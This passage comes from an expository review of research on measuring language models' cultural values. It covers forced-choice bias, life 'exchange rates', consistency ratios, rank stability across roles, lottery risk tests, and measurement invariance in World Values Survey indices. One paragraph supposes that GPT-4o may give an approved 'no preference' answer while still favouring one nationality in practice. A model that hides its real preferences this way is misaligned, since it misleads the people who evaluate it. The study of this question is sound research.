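Khan and colleagues then checked whether a few cultural dimensions predict the others. Each model answered the VSM questions as a typical person from each of 13 countries (out of 65). An algorithm grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, and then by every smaller set of them. Groups based on only one or two dimensions matched the groups based on all six barely better than chance. Human scores gave the same result, so this finding is mainly about Hofstede's dimensions. A model or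 country that scores like the United States on individualism may not resemble it on the others.

In the last of these tests, the models answered GlobalOpinionQA questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. Their answers were 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. A prompt optimised by software on half of the questions reduced the ratio to 1.94. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they have to choose a single option, while the human figures are presumably averages, since GlobalOpinionQA records the answers of whole countries. If two countries average 0.50 and 0.55 on a question, they are 0.05 apart, but a model choosing one of the four options can get no closer to the first country than 0.17. A real citizen would do badly on the test for the same reason.

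Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they ran a limited set of experiments and that models may be stable in particular circumstances. They do not claim that evaluations of cultural alignment are fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register experiments in advance, so that they cannot pick the format that gives the most striking result, and have others try to disprove the findings.

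### Lives, exchange rates and "no preference"

Khan and colleagues also challenged a result on the value that GPT-4o places on human lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", with no way to express indifference. The researchers asked for each choice in both orders and usually ten times per prompt. They then estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model favours it. The probability of choosing x over y is

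P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal averages give 50 percent, and the probability approaches 100 percent as the gap between them grows relative to the variances.

Such utilities fit well only if the choices are coherent. No set of utilities can explain a model choosing x over y, y over z and z over x. Random choices would produce such a cycle in 25 percent of triples, while the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent. The utilities also remained highly correlated when Mazeika and colleagues changed the wording, layout or option labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. These results are good evidence that the answers are not mostly noise. But the list ranges from trivial outcomes to momentous ones, and a high correlation over such a wide range can hide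 changes in how a model ranks outcomes of similar importance.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility curve for saving lives of each nationality, U(N) = a × ln N + b, where N is the number of people saved. The exchange rate between two nationalities is the ratio of the numbers of people at which the two utilities are equal. If the curves have the same slope a, this ratio, N₂/N₁, is exp((b₁ − b₂) / a). GPT-4o's curves implied an exchange rate of about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

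The exponential makes this figure sensitive to the slope. A gap of 1.15 between the curves gives a ratio of 10 if the slope is 0.5, but about 3 if the slope is 1. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities, or from a weak one combined with answers that respond little to the number of people saved.

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether to save a person from one country or a person from another, for every pair drawn from 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison.

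This refutes the idea that GPT-4o's forced answers show what it will say about the worth of lives whenever somebody asks. A person who cares equally about two charities but has to pick one may always pick the one with the more familiar name. Her consistent choices would not mean that she values that charity more. GPT-4o's ranking of countries may be a similar tie-breaker.

This result does not show that the ranking is random, since the same ranking appeared again when the neutral option was missing. Nor is it evidence against the coherence of the other choices, because Khan and colleagues tested only choices about lives. The answer "no preference" may also be a trained reply. Mazeika and colleagues had already remarked that GPT-4o might deny such preferences if asked directly. A model could give the approved answer to a question about equality and still favour one nationality when it allocates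 medical supplies.

Mazeika and colleagues compared unequal numbers of lives without a neutral option, whereas Khan and colleagues offered a neutral option but put one life on each side. A better test would let GPT-4o choose between saving ten Americans, saving one Japanese person and "no preference". If it chose the ten Americans, the forced ranking would look like a tie-breaker. If it chose the Japanese person or "no preference", the exchange rate would be harder to dismiss.

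When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between 3,000 dollars and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to 10,000 dollars, and the car when they lowered it to 1,000. They found the same pattern in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered "B" instead. They conclude that always giving the same letter is a way to express indifference when the format does not allow it, and that averaging the two orders correctly turns it into a 50–50 preference. They count the better fit of the utilities after averaging as strong evidence, but it is weaker than that, since averaging would also improve the fit if the bias were a defect that shows only when preferences are weak. The car example does support the more modest claim that a model can have a position bias on some questions and clear preferences on others.

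### Reasons and free text

Letting models write freely may avoid distortions caused by forced choices. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) used WVS questions and Hofstede's dimensions, and found stronger cultural alignment when models were not forced to choose an option. Reordering the options made the answers inconsistent. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024), a benchmark based on the GLOBE study, also supports using free text. When its models rated statements on a scale, the Chinese ones scored higher on every cultural dimension, which suggests that they used the scale differently. Their free-text answers gave a more plausible picture.

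Both studies judge a format partly by how well its results match human data. A better match may only mean that free text brings out more of what a model has learned about a country, not that it measures the model's own values better.

The closed format also has practical advantages. When Rupprecht and colleagues did not force a choice, their models rarely gave a countable answer. Reading the probabilities of the option labels avoids this problem, but *Probable but Not Valid* points out that in chat models the most probable label often differs from the answer the model writes out. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compared models' answers to the WVS in three languages with those of people in five countries. Having the models reason step by step, or drawing answers at random instead of taking the most probable one, significantly changed how closely they matched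 people. Depending on the set-up, the usual method could overstate or understate a model's similarity to people.

A model's answer to a question can also depend on whether it answers other questions at the same time. Kreutner and colleagues had models imitate American survey respondents who rated their feelings towards social groups from 0 to 100. When Llama 3.3 70B answered all the questions in one reply, its answers were about 8 percent closer to the real distributions of responses than when it answered them separately. People usually answer a value survey as a whole, so a researcher who asks a model each question in a fresh conversation is giving it a different task.

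Some preferences carry over to free text. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among many paintings would give a much lower figure.

### Evidence that large models are fairly consistent

In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues found that a few models changed their answers to value questions when the wording changed, or when they could write freely instead of choosing an option. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), Moore, Deshpande and Yang reached a more favourable conclusion. Their 8,000 questions covered more than 300 topics, from euthanasia to Thanksgiving. GPT-4 wrote the questions and paraphrases, and the researchers checked the English ones by hand. They tested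 models including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 165 people answered some of the same questions.

Moore and colleagues measured inconsistency on a scale where 0 means that a respondent's answers agree perfectly. When there are two possible answers, a complete switch from one to the other scores about 0.46. Across related questions on a single topic, people averaged 0.29 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 averaged 0.19. The larger models were also at least as consistent as people across paraphrases of the same question. They were somewhat less consistent in free text than in multiple choice.

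Consistency depended on the topic. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, and people's consistency also varied by topic. Chat models were more consistent on uncontroversial subjects. This is a problem for value surveys, which mostly ask about subjects people disagree about.

The comparison with people also favors the models, because people could only answer yes or no, while the measure used the models' probabilities. Someone who is evenly divided on euthanasia may say yes to one question and no to the next, and be counted as highly inconsistent. A model whose probability of "yes" falls from 55 to 45 percent has also switched its more likely answer, but it counts as almost unchanged. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 50 percent on every question would score as perfectly consistent without holding any view. This may partly explain why base models, which have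 not yet been trained to act as assistants, were mostly more consistent than chat models.

Several results suggest that larger models answer more consistently. Moore and colleagues found an order bias in most of the small models they tested but not in the large ones, and Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects became rarer as models grew larger. Mistral 7B is an exception to this pattern. None of these studies included a model from 2026.

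The evidence on newer models is mixed. Asseri and Asseri's results for JEV in Arabic show that a 2026 model can still be sensitive to the request format. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that current chat and reasoning models still lean strongly towards "yes" or "no" on logic questions, although calibration could often remove this bias. By contrast, a 2026 benchmark of authoritarian attitudes showed only a small order effect. A small shift can still matter if the models differ little from one another, so researchers also need to calculate the ratio of such shifts to the differences between models.

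## Repeated measurements and the share of variation that belongs to the model

Rewording a question might move a model's answer by half a point on a ten-point scale. That shift can reverse the order of two models that are 0.3 points apart, but it hardly matters if they are four points apart. Researchers therefore have to measure each model many times and compare the variation within each model with the differences between models.

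### A ratio of noise to signal

Nguyen and Ahmad made this comparison for the ten items of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They gave each of their 12 models every item under 30 system prompts, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones. The standard tone was the one Tao and colleagues had used. The friendly tone added phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative tone asked for a direct and decisive answer. To measure how much the answers varied by chance alone, they also sent one fixed prompt ten times, each with a different random seed for sampling tokens.

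For each model and item, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio from three standard deviations:

Ratio = (deviation across seeds + deviation across prompts) / deviation between models

Suppose a model's answers about God have a standard deviation of 0.3 across seeds and 0.9 across prompts, and the average answers of the 12 models have a standard deviation of 1.5. The ratio of noise to the difference between models is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.5 = 0.80. When this ratio is above 1, the noise in a single answer exceeds the typical difference between models, so one answer cannot reliably distinguish the model from the group average.

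Adding the two deviations overstates the noise. If chance and wording act independently, their variances add, so the combined deviation is √(0.3² + 0.9²) = 0.95 and the ratio is 0.63. Adding the deviations makes Nguyen and Ahmad more likely to reach their main finding, that many items are unreliable. They call their version conservative, but that would be true if they wanted to show that an item is reliable.

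The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and item (42 percent), and above 2 for 14 of them. Three other combinations had too few answers because the model refused. Combining the published deviations by the root sum of squares leaves 37 combinations above 1 (32 percent). The table gives each model's average position on the map under the standard tone, and its ratios as Nguyen and Ahmad calculated them.

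| Model | Survival–self-expression | Traditional–secular | Median ratio | Items above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | none | none | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
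| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | none | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

The nine models with at most 8 billion parameters account for 40 of the 49 high ratios. But size doesn't fully explain which models are unreliable, since GPT-4o had six unreliable items and GPT-4o-mini only two, although both come from the same developer and answered the same prompts. The abortion question had the highest median ratio of any item (1.38), followed by the postmaterialism battery (1.18). The index of qualities that children should learn had the lowest (0.00).

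Tone alone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 map units, comparable to the distances between countries on the map, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by at most 0.11. Some of this movement may be reasonable, because a respondent may answer differently when asked to be frank. The friendly and combative prompts also ask for an honest or frank answer, which the standard prompt does not.

The results for Qwen2.5 3B also show how little stability proves. The model gave the same answer under every prompt on nine of the ten items, yet it is so far up the secular axis that Nguyen and Ahmad had to draw it at the edge of their map. A small model that always defaults to the same number is perfectly reliable by this measure. Nguyen and Ahmad describe the ratio as a check of reliability, not validity.

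### Problems with the ratio

The denominator depends on which models the researchers chose. If they replaced the most unusual models in the example with more typical ones, and the deviation between models fell from 1.5 to 0.8, the ratio would rise from 0.80 to 1.50 even though the answers of the model being measured stayed the same. Nguyen and Ahmad call this deviation the "cultural signal", but models can also differ because one of them is too small to understand the question or has learned to give cautious answers. Anyone who wants to match a model with a country needs to know how far apart countries are, and Khan and colleagues used that distance for comparison.

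The numerator is incomplete for the three models that Nguyen and Ahmad could access only through the developers' services. Anthropic's service does not let users set a seed, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a seed deviation of zero on every item, and its true ratios may be higher. Nguyen and Ahmad write in one place that they used each service's default temperature, and in others that they used temperature 0 or that the settings were fully deterministic. If they used the default, the deviation across prompts already includes some chance variation, and the ratio counts it twice.

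Wording also affects the ratio. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God", partly to get around a refusal by AceGPT-7B, and the median ratio for that item was 1.45. It fell to 0.95 when they went back to the original survey question.

The paper's text reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its most common answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 prompt variants, which would mean that it hardly had a usual answer. However, the chart's caption defines this number as departures from the answer to one reference prompt. Suppose the model answered 5 to the reference prompt and four variants, and 8 to the other 25. Its usual answer would clearly be 8, but 25 of the 29 variants would still differ from the reference. The standard deviation would be 1.1, close to the 1.2 that the paper reports. The number could therefore result from one unrepresentative reference answer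 and does not show that the model was erratic.

### Why more repetitions help less than more wordings

The same three deviations give the share of the variation that belongs to the model. If 1.5 is the true deviation between models, this share is

1.5² / (1.5² + 0.9² + 0.3²) = 2.25 / 3.15 = 71 percent

Repeating one prompt 20 times and averaging the answers divides only the chance variance by 20, which raises the model's share of the variation to 73 percent. Using 20 differently worded prompts once each takes the same number of queries but divides both the chance variance and the variance from wording by 20, which raises the share to 98 percent.

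In practice, repeating questions adds little information. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) asked most of its models every question 30 times at temperature 0. A model's answers to a given question were nearly always identical, so more than 6,000 answers per model carried about as much information as 227 independent ones. The paper also cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the number of repetitions from one to 20 raised the share of dependable variation only from 0.347 to 0.365.

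Averaging over many prompts gives a precise average for that set of prompts, but another set may have a different average. The shift of 2.41 units in Mistral 7B is the difference between the averages for two tones, each over ten prompts, so adding more prompts in the same tones would not remove it.

### Scores that move while the ranking holds

In Nguyen and Ahmad's data, the friendly and combative tones both moved the models, on average, towards self-expression and secular values. If a change in the prompt raised every model's score by the same amount, the models would stay in the same order even though their scores changed. A researcher could then still say which of two models is more secular, but not how secular either is. Rank-order stability is the degree to which models keep their order.

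Didenko and colleagues built the GYROval benchmark to test it. They replaced survey questions with 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. Half contrast obedience with emancipation (autonomy, choice, equality and voice), and the other half contrast sacred with secular values. A model's score is the share of its choices that are emancipative or secular. The scenarios cover seven themes, such as family and work, and four roles for the model: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf and judging somebody else's behaviour. The 20 models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and several Russian models. Eleven of them also answered in Russian and at a second temperature.

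Average scores varied by more than 20 percent of the scale, both across roles and across themes. Averaged over all models and both axes, the share of emancipative or secular choices was 0.57 when the model acted as an agent and 0.80 when it judged others. By theme, it ranged from 0.55 for science to 0.76 for family.

To see whether the ranking held, Didenko and colleagues used Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between several rankings. Suppose three models, A, B and C, have the following ranks in four roles:

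| Model | Advisor | Agent | Choosing | Judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

If the roles agreed perfectly, the totals would be 4, 8 and 12, as far apart as they can be. If the roles had nothing in common, the totals would tend to be similar. W compares the actual spread of the totals with the largest possible spread:

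W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. In the example, S = (5 − 8)² + (8 − 8)² + (11 − 8)² = 18, and W = 12 × 18 / (16 × 24) = 0.56. W is 1 when the rankings are identical. Random rankings give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.25 with four roles and 0.50 with two languages, so values for different numbers of rankings are not directly comparable. The benchmark's results, corrected for tied ranks, were as follows.

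| What changed | Models | W, obedient–emancipative | W, sacred–secular | Average by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role (4) | 20 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Theme (7) | 20 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Language (2) | 11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Temperature (2) | 11 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

All eight values are higher than random rankings would be likely to produce. Didenko and colleagues conclude that the order of the models holds under all four changes. This is convincing for language and temperature. However, temperature is only one of the choices that determine how software turns probabilities into answers, and *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* found larger effects from such choices.

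The conclusion is too generous for role and theme, because doing better than chance is a low standard. A W of 0.51 over four roles corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.35 between pairs of roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both axes, but models in the middle often moved by 9 to 14 places out of 20. T-lite, a Russian model, went from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis, and gpt-oss-120b went from 4th to 18th on the secular axis.

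Part of the shift of more than 20 percent comes from the scenarios rather than the roles. Each role has its own scenarios, 28 per axis, so a model may score higher as a judge because the judge scenarios make the emancipative choice more attractive. Didenko and colleagues exchanged scenarios between roles and estimated that even perfectly stable models would have an average rank correlation of only about 0.56 on the secular axis and 0.80 on the emancipative one. The actual correlations were lower, at 0.35 and 0.65, so the role probably does affect how the models rank.

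The role affects some models more than others. On the emancipative axis, the gap between a model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring roles was 0.07 for DeepSeek v3.2 and 0.46 for GigaChat 2 Max. These differences are why the models' order changes with the role, since an equal shift in every model would leave the order intact.

A more serious weakness is that the options always appeared in the same order. The emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where software could identify it. A model that strongly favoured the second option would therefore score high in every role, theme and language, and its bias would look like a stable value. Didenko and colleagues mention a pilot study that found no substantial order effect, but they have no record of how many scenarios or which models it used.

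They also used only one prompt template. In their discussion, they call the procedure robust to changes in prompt wording, but they did not test this. The evidence they cite from other benchmarks is discouraging. In a 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues, W across differently worded prompts was below 0.55 for 10 of 25 tasks.

### Newer models and a choice between lotteries

More recent models can be almost perfectly stable, at least on questions that allow a calculation. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on gambling choices rather than value surveys. A model chooses between a gamble, with a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) and otherwise nothing, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers repeated each choice 50 times and estimated the certainty equivalent,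 the sure amount at which the model is equally likely to choose either option. A model that chooses only by average payoff switches to the sure amount at about 10 tokens, and a cautious one switches at a lower amount.

Mikaelson and colleagues measured two kinds of stability. They measured sampling stability as the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent over repetitions of the same prompt. They measured perturbation stability, which concerns changes to the prompt that should not matter, as the largest difference between versions. Both measure spread, so a higher number means a less stable model. The table gives the results in tokens. The last two rows exclude the most extreme fifth of the versions.

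| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Order of the two options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 37 rewordings | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 31 added sentences | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

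The paper describes Claude Opus 5 as substantially more stable than the other models, but its numbers show the opposite. They also show why shifts have to be compared with the differences between models. In a similar game in the same paper, Claude Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.1 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 9.5. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately moved Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by more than three times this gap.

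Mikaelson and colleagues also tested 15 OpenAI models from five generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Both kinds of instability generally fell with each generation, with a few exceptions among the smaller versions, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones of the same generation. The full-size models' certainty equivalents also moved closer to the gamble's average payoff, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure counts as risk-neutral, because a model that takes the gamble over 9 tokens but not over 10 has a switching point of about 9.5.

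The researchers suspect the two trends have a common cause. A model that calculates each option's average payoff and picks the option with the larger one will give the same answer however the question is worded, even if it has no lasting attitude to risk. Older models fit this explanation because they came closer to the average payoff when the prompt made the calculation easier, for example by letting them reason first.

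In realistic scenarios where a low outcome had a stated consequence, such as the seizure of a bank, the models were cautious but still stable. Rewording moved their switching point by only 1 to 6 percent of the range between the gamble's two payoffs. In scenarios where the models had to judge for themselves how bad a low outcome was, rewording moved the switching point by 15 to 24 percent. Stability seems to depend on whether the question suggests one obvious rule.

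Questions about abortion or national pride have no average payoff to calculate, so these results are weak evidence that new models would answer a value survey consistently. Even among lottery questions, stability on one did not carry over to others. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for gambles worth 10 dollars on average but became more cautious as the stakes rose, and at 10 million dollars it accepted a sure amount about 8 percent below the average payoff.

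Refusals can also depend on irrelevant details. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI system should have, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first in the prompt, but 1 percent of the time when the sure option came first. A researcher who used only one order would have concluded that the model usually refuses such questions or that it almost always answers them.

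### Region, rank and exact position

The broadest claim, that the models fall on the self-expression side of the map, holds up best. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on that side, although they came from American, European and Chinese developers and ranged from 1.5 billion parameters to large commercial systems. The other two tones moved the average further in that direction. The claim is still limited to English prompts that ask the model to answer as a human being, and to ten items, some of which make little sense for a machine.

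Claims about rank are defensible when the models' scores are far apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed near the top of GYROval under every change of role, although reversing the options could still change its place. Claims about models ranked close together, such as that the eighth is more secular than the twelfth, have hardly any support.

We can learn very little from a model's exact position on the map. Tao and colleagues placed GPT-4o 0.20 units from Finland. Nguyen and Ahmad used the same questions and descriptions of the respondent, and placed it 0.45 units from the reference point they took from that study. They built their map from country averages instead of individual answers, which may account for some of the difference. But if the way the map is built can move a model by more than its distance from the nearest country, knowing which country is nearest is not informative.

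Nguyen and Ahmad recommend reporting the uncertainty around each position and drawing no cultural conclusions from items with a ratio above 1. For GPT-4o, that would rule out six of the ten items and leave four, which are too few to place it on the map.

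## Statistical tests of whether the items measure the same thing

A score that combines several answers, such as a position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, is meaningful only if the answers measure the same thing. Two groups' scores are comparable only if the answers relate to that thing in the same way in both groups. Several WVS scales fail tests of this across countries. Language models' answers are often strongly correlated, but the evidence so far suggests that these correlations have little to do with what the questionnaires are supposed to measure.

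### Traits, loadings and three levels of invariance

A latent trait is a characteristic that researchers can't observe directly, such as how much somebody values independence, and have to infer from several answers. The standard model assumes that the trait influences each answer:

Answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The loading is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer of a person whose trait is zero. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread question.

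*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* describes the three levels of measurement invariance that researchers usually test. Configural invariance requires the same items to have substantial loadings on the trait in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that one unit of the trait is the same size across groups and researchers can compare how strongly the trait is associated with other variables, such as education. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well, and is the traditional condition for comparing group averages.

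Suppose people in countries A and B value independence equally, with an average trait level of 4. They rate from 1 to 10 how important it is for children to learn independence. In A the intercept is 3 and the loading is 1, so the average answer is 3 + 1 × 4 = 7. In B the translator chose a word that also suggests disobedience, which lowers everybody's answer by one point, so the average is 6 even though the trait level is the same. If the translation had instead halved the loading, B's average would be 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. The gap between the countries would then depend on the trait level: two points at a level of 4, but one point at a level of 2.

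A researcher with only the item on independence could not tell a bad translation from a real difference between A and B. Other items help, because if B matches A on all of them, the independence item is probably at fault. But if people in B answer every item one point lower, the whole gap will look like a difference in the trait. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that scores are comparable. Bratt (2025) makes the same argument in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*.

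### Scales from the World Values Survey that fail

In *Global attitude measurement* (1998), MacIntosh tested the WVS postmaterialism scale with a Rasch model, which assumes that one trait accounts for the pattern of answers. He found that the scale did not measure a single dimension. Some items were also biased, even after he controlled for gender, education, age and country.

In 2016 Alemán and Woods tested both axes of the map with WVS data from 1981 to 2014. According to Sokolov's *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018), they found the scores mostly comparable only among a few Western post-industrial societies. They also tested the index of emancipative values, which Welzel had developed from the self-expression axis, but in only four of the ten cultural zones into which he divides the world. Three of those zones were represented by only one country each.

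Sokolov tested the index in all ten zones. The index has twelve items in four groups of three, which Welzel calls autonomy, choice, equality and voice. In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was negative, below 0.3 or not statistically significant. The index therefore fails even configural invariance, and the same total score can mean different things in different zones. The result also matters for the map because it shares several items with the index, including abortion, homosexuality and some of the goals in the postmaterialism battery.

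The exception was choice, which consists of the questions on whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality can be justified. It passed an approximate test that allows loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between countries. Sokolov warns that this method is new, and *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* cites later simulations in which accurate rankings required tighter limits than the method's developers first suggested. Still, the evidence for comparability is stronger for these three questions, which Minkov also used, than for any others in the index.

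### Whether links to other variables can validate a scale

Welzel and Inglehart replied to Alemán and Woods that such tests do not apply to their indices. Their argument depends on the difference between reflective and formative measures. In a reflective measure, the trait causes the answers, so the answers should correlate, whereas the components of a formative measure define the total and need not correlate. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which a researcher can measure by adding up beer, wine and spirits even if people who drink a lot of beer drink no wine.

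On this view, an index's validity depends on how well it predicts other things. Welzel and Inglehart point out that their indices explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in many measures of development, cultural heritage and institutions across about 100 countries. In a reply that Maksim Rudnev published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complained that scholars who insist on internal coherence reject measures that are strongly linked to the variables they should predict.

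The comparison with alcohol works poorly for values. Beer and wine share a unit, grams of alcohol, so a litre of beer can replace a certain amount of wine. Acceptance of abortion and a preference for imaginative children share no such unit. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, observes that a middling score can mean high tolerance with little emphasis on independence, the reverse, or a moderate amount of both. Sokolov adds that Inglehart and Welzel's own theory needs values that exist in individuals, because it holds that development leads to democracy by changing what people want and therefore how they act. If values influence people's actions, they should also influence their survey answers, which is the reflective model.

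Prediction is also weaker evidence than it seems. Sokolov correlated the index and its four parts with a measure of effective democracy in 58 countries.

| Part of the index | What the items ask about | Correlation with effective democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | divorce, abortion, homosexuality | 0.81 |
| Equality | women's access to education, jobs and political leadership | 0.73 |
| Voice | free speech, more say in government and in work and local life | 0.58 |
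| Autonomy | independence and imagination rather than obedience in children | 0.57 |
| Whole index | all twelve items | 0.83 |

Choice alone predicted democracy almost as well as the whole index. When Sokolov entered voice in a regression with choice or equality, voice was no longer significant. So an index can predict well because of some of its parts, even if the others measure something else or very little. An index that measured only development would also predict democracy well.

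Welzel and Inglehart also argue that they compare countries, not individuals, and that random errors cancel out in a country's average. Random errors do, but a mistranslation or a local habit of answering affects everybody in a country. Suppose nearly everyone in two countries agrees equally with a statement, but people in one habitually tick "strongly agree" (4) and people in the other tick "agree" (3). Their averages differ by a full point on a four-point scale, and interviewing more people will not reduce the gap. If the habit affects several items, it also makes those items correlate across countries. In a simulation by Sokolov, errors of this kind easily doubled the correlation. His one test on real data showed a smaller effect. The correlation between choice and willingness to fight for one's country weakened from −0.50 to −0.44 when he corrected the choice scores for measurement error.

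### The arithmetic of closed scales

In 2021 Welzel and three co-authors offered another explanation for the failed tests. In their later rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, they describe non-invariance as an arithmetic artefact that arises when groups have different averages on scales with fixed end points.

In an invented example, half the people in country A accept divorce, and the same people accept homosexuality, so the two answers correlate perfectly. In country B, half the people also accept divorce, but only 5 percent accept homosexuality, all of whom accept divorce too. Attitudes are equally orderly in both countries, because nobody accepts homosexuality while rejecting divorce. But in country B the correlation cannot exceed 0.23, because most people who accept divorce reject homosexuality. A test based on ordinary correlations would therefore find different structures in the two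 countries, even if everybody understood the questions the same way.

*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2022) answers that methods for ordered categories deal with this problem. These methods assume that people vary continuously in their tolerance and answer yes once it passes a threshold. A higher threshold for homosexuality in country B then explains why so few people there accept it, without implying that the two attitudes are less closely related.

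Welzel and his co-authors are right about ordinary correlations, so their argument may explain why the items failed some published tests. It does not explain Sokolov's results well, because he used a method for ordered categories. Low averages can also weaken a positive correlation but not make it negative, and some of his loadings were negative. The argument casts more doubt on the results of Alemán and Woods, because Sokolov says they did not make clear whether they had allowed for ordered categories.

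Meuleman and colleagues also object that Welzel and his co-authors gave too little theoretical justification for treating values as formative, and that validating scores by their correlations with outside measures assumes the scores are comparable. If a translation error lowers one country's score, it also changes the correlation with democracy. Poortinga and his co-authors make a similar point in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, using simulations and the WVS choice items, but they agree with Welzel that relying narrowly on a single statistical tool can mislead when the data violate its assumptions.

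Meuleman and colleagues have the better argument on whether outside links can replace tests of the items. But a failed test does not show how wrong a comparison is. Bratt used answers from 546,954 people in 39 countries to questions on social and political trust, and found that simple country averages were practically indistinguishable from factor scores that allowed for some non-invariance. Those are narrow scales from a carefully run European survey, so the result doesn't justify comparing countries worldwide on a twelve-item index. It does mean that a failed test alone is a poor reason to dismiss a large difference between countries.

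Welzel and Inglehart defend their indices mainly with correlations across countries. These correlations are no evidence that a language model's score on the same items predicts anything about the model.

### Agreement with everything

Researchers often treat a high Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how strongly items correlate, as a sign that a scale measures one trait. Suppose three models rate four statements in favour of obedience from 1 to 5. One gives every statement a 5, another gives every statement a 3, and the third gives every statement a 1. The items correlate perfectly, alpha is 1, and the models seem to differ greatly in how much they value obedience.

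Suppose the researcher replaces two of the statements with their opposites, such as "children should question their parents". The first model still answers 5 every time. Agreement with an opposite statement counts against obedience, so the researcher recodes those two 5s as 1s, and the model's average falls to 3. The other two models also average 3. The models differed only in which number they tended to give, so their different scores on the original scale did not reflect different values.

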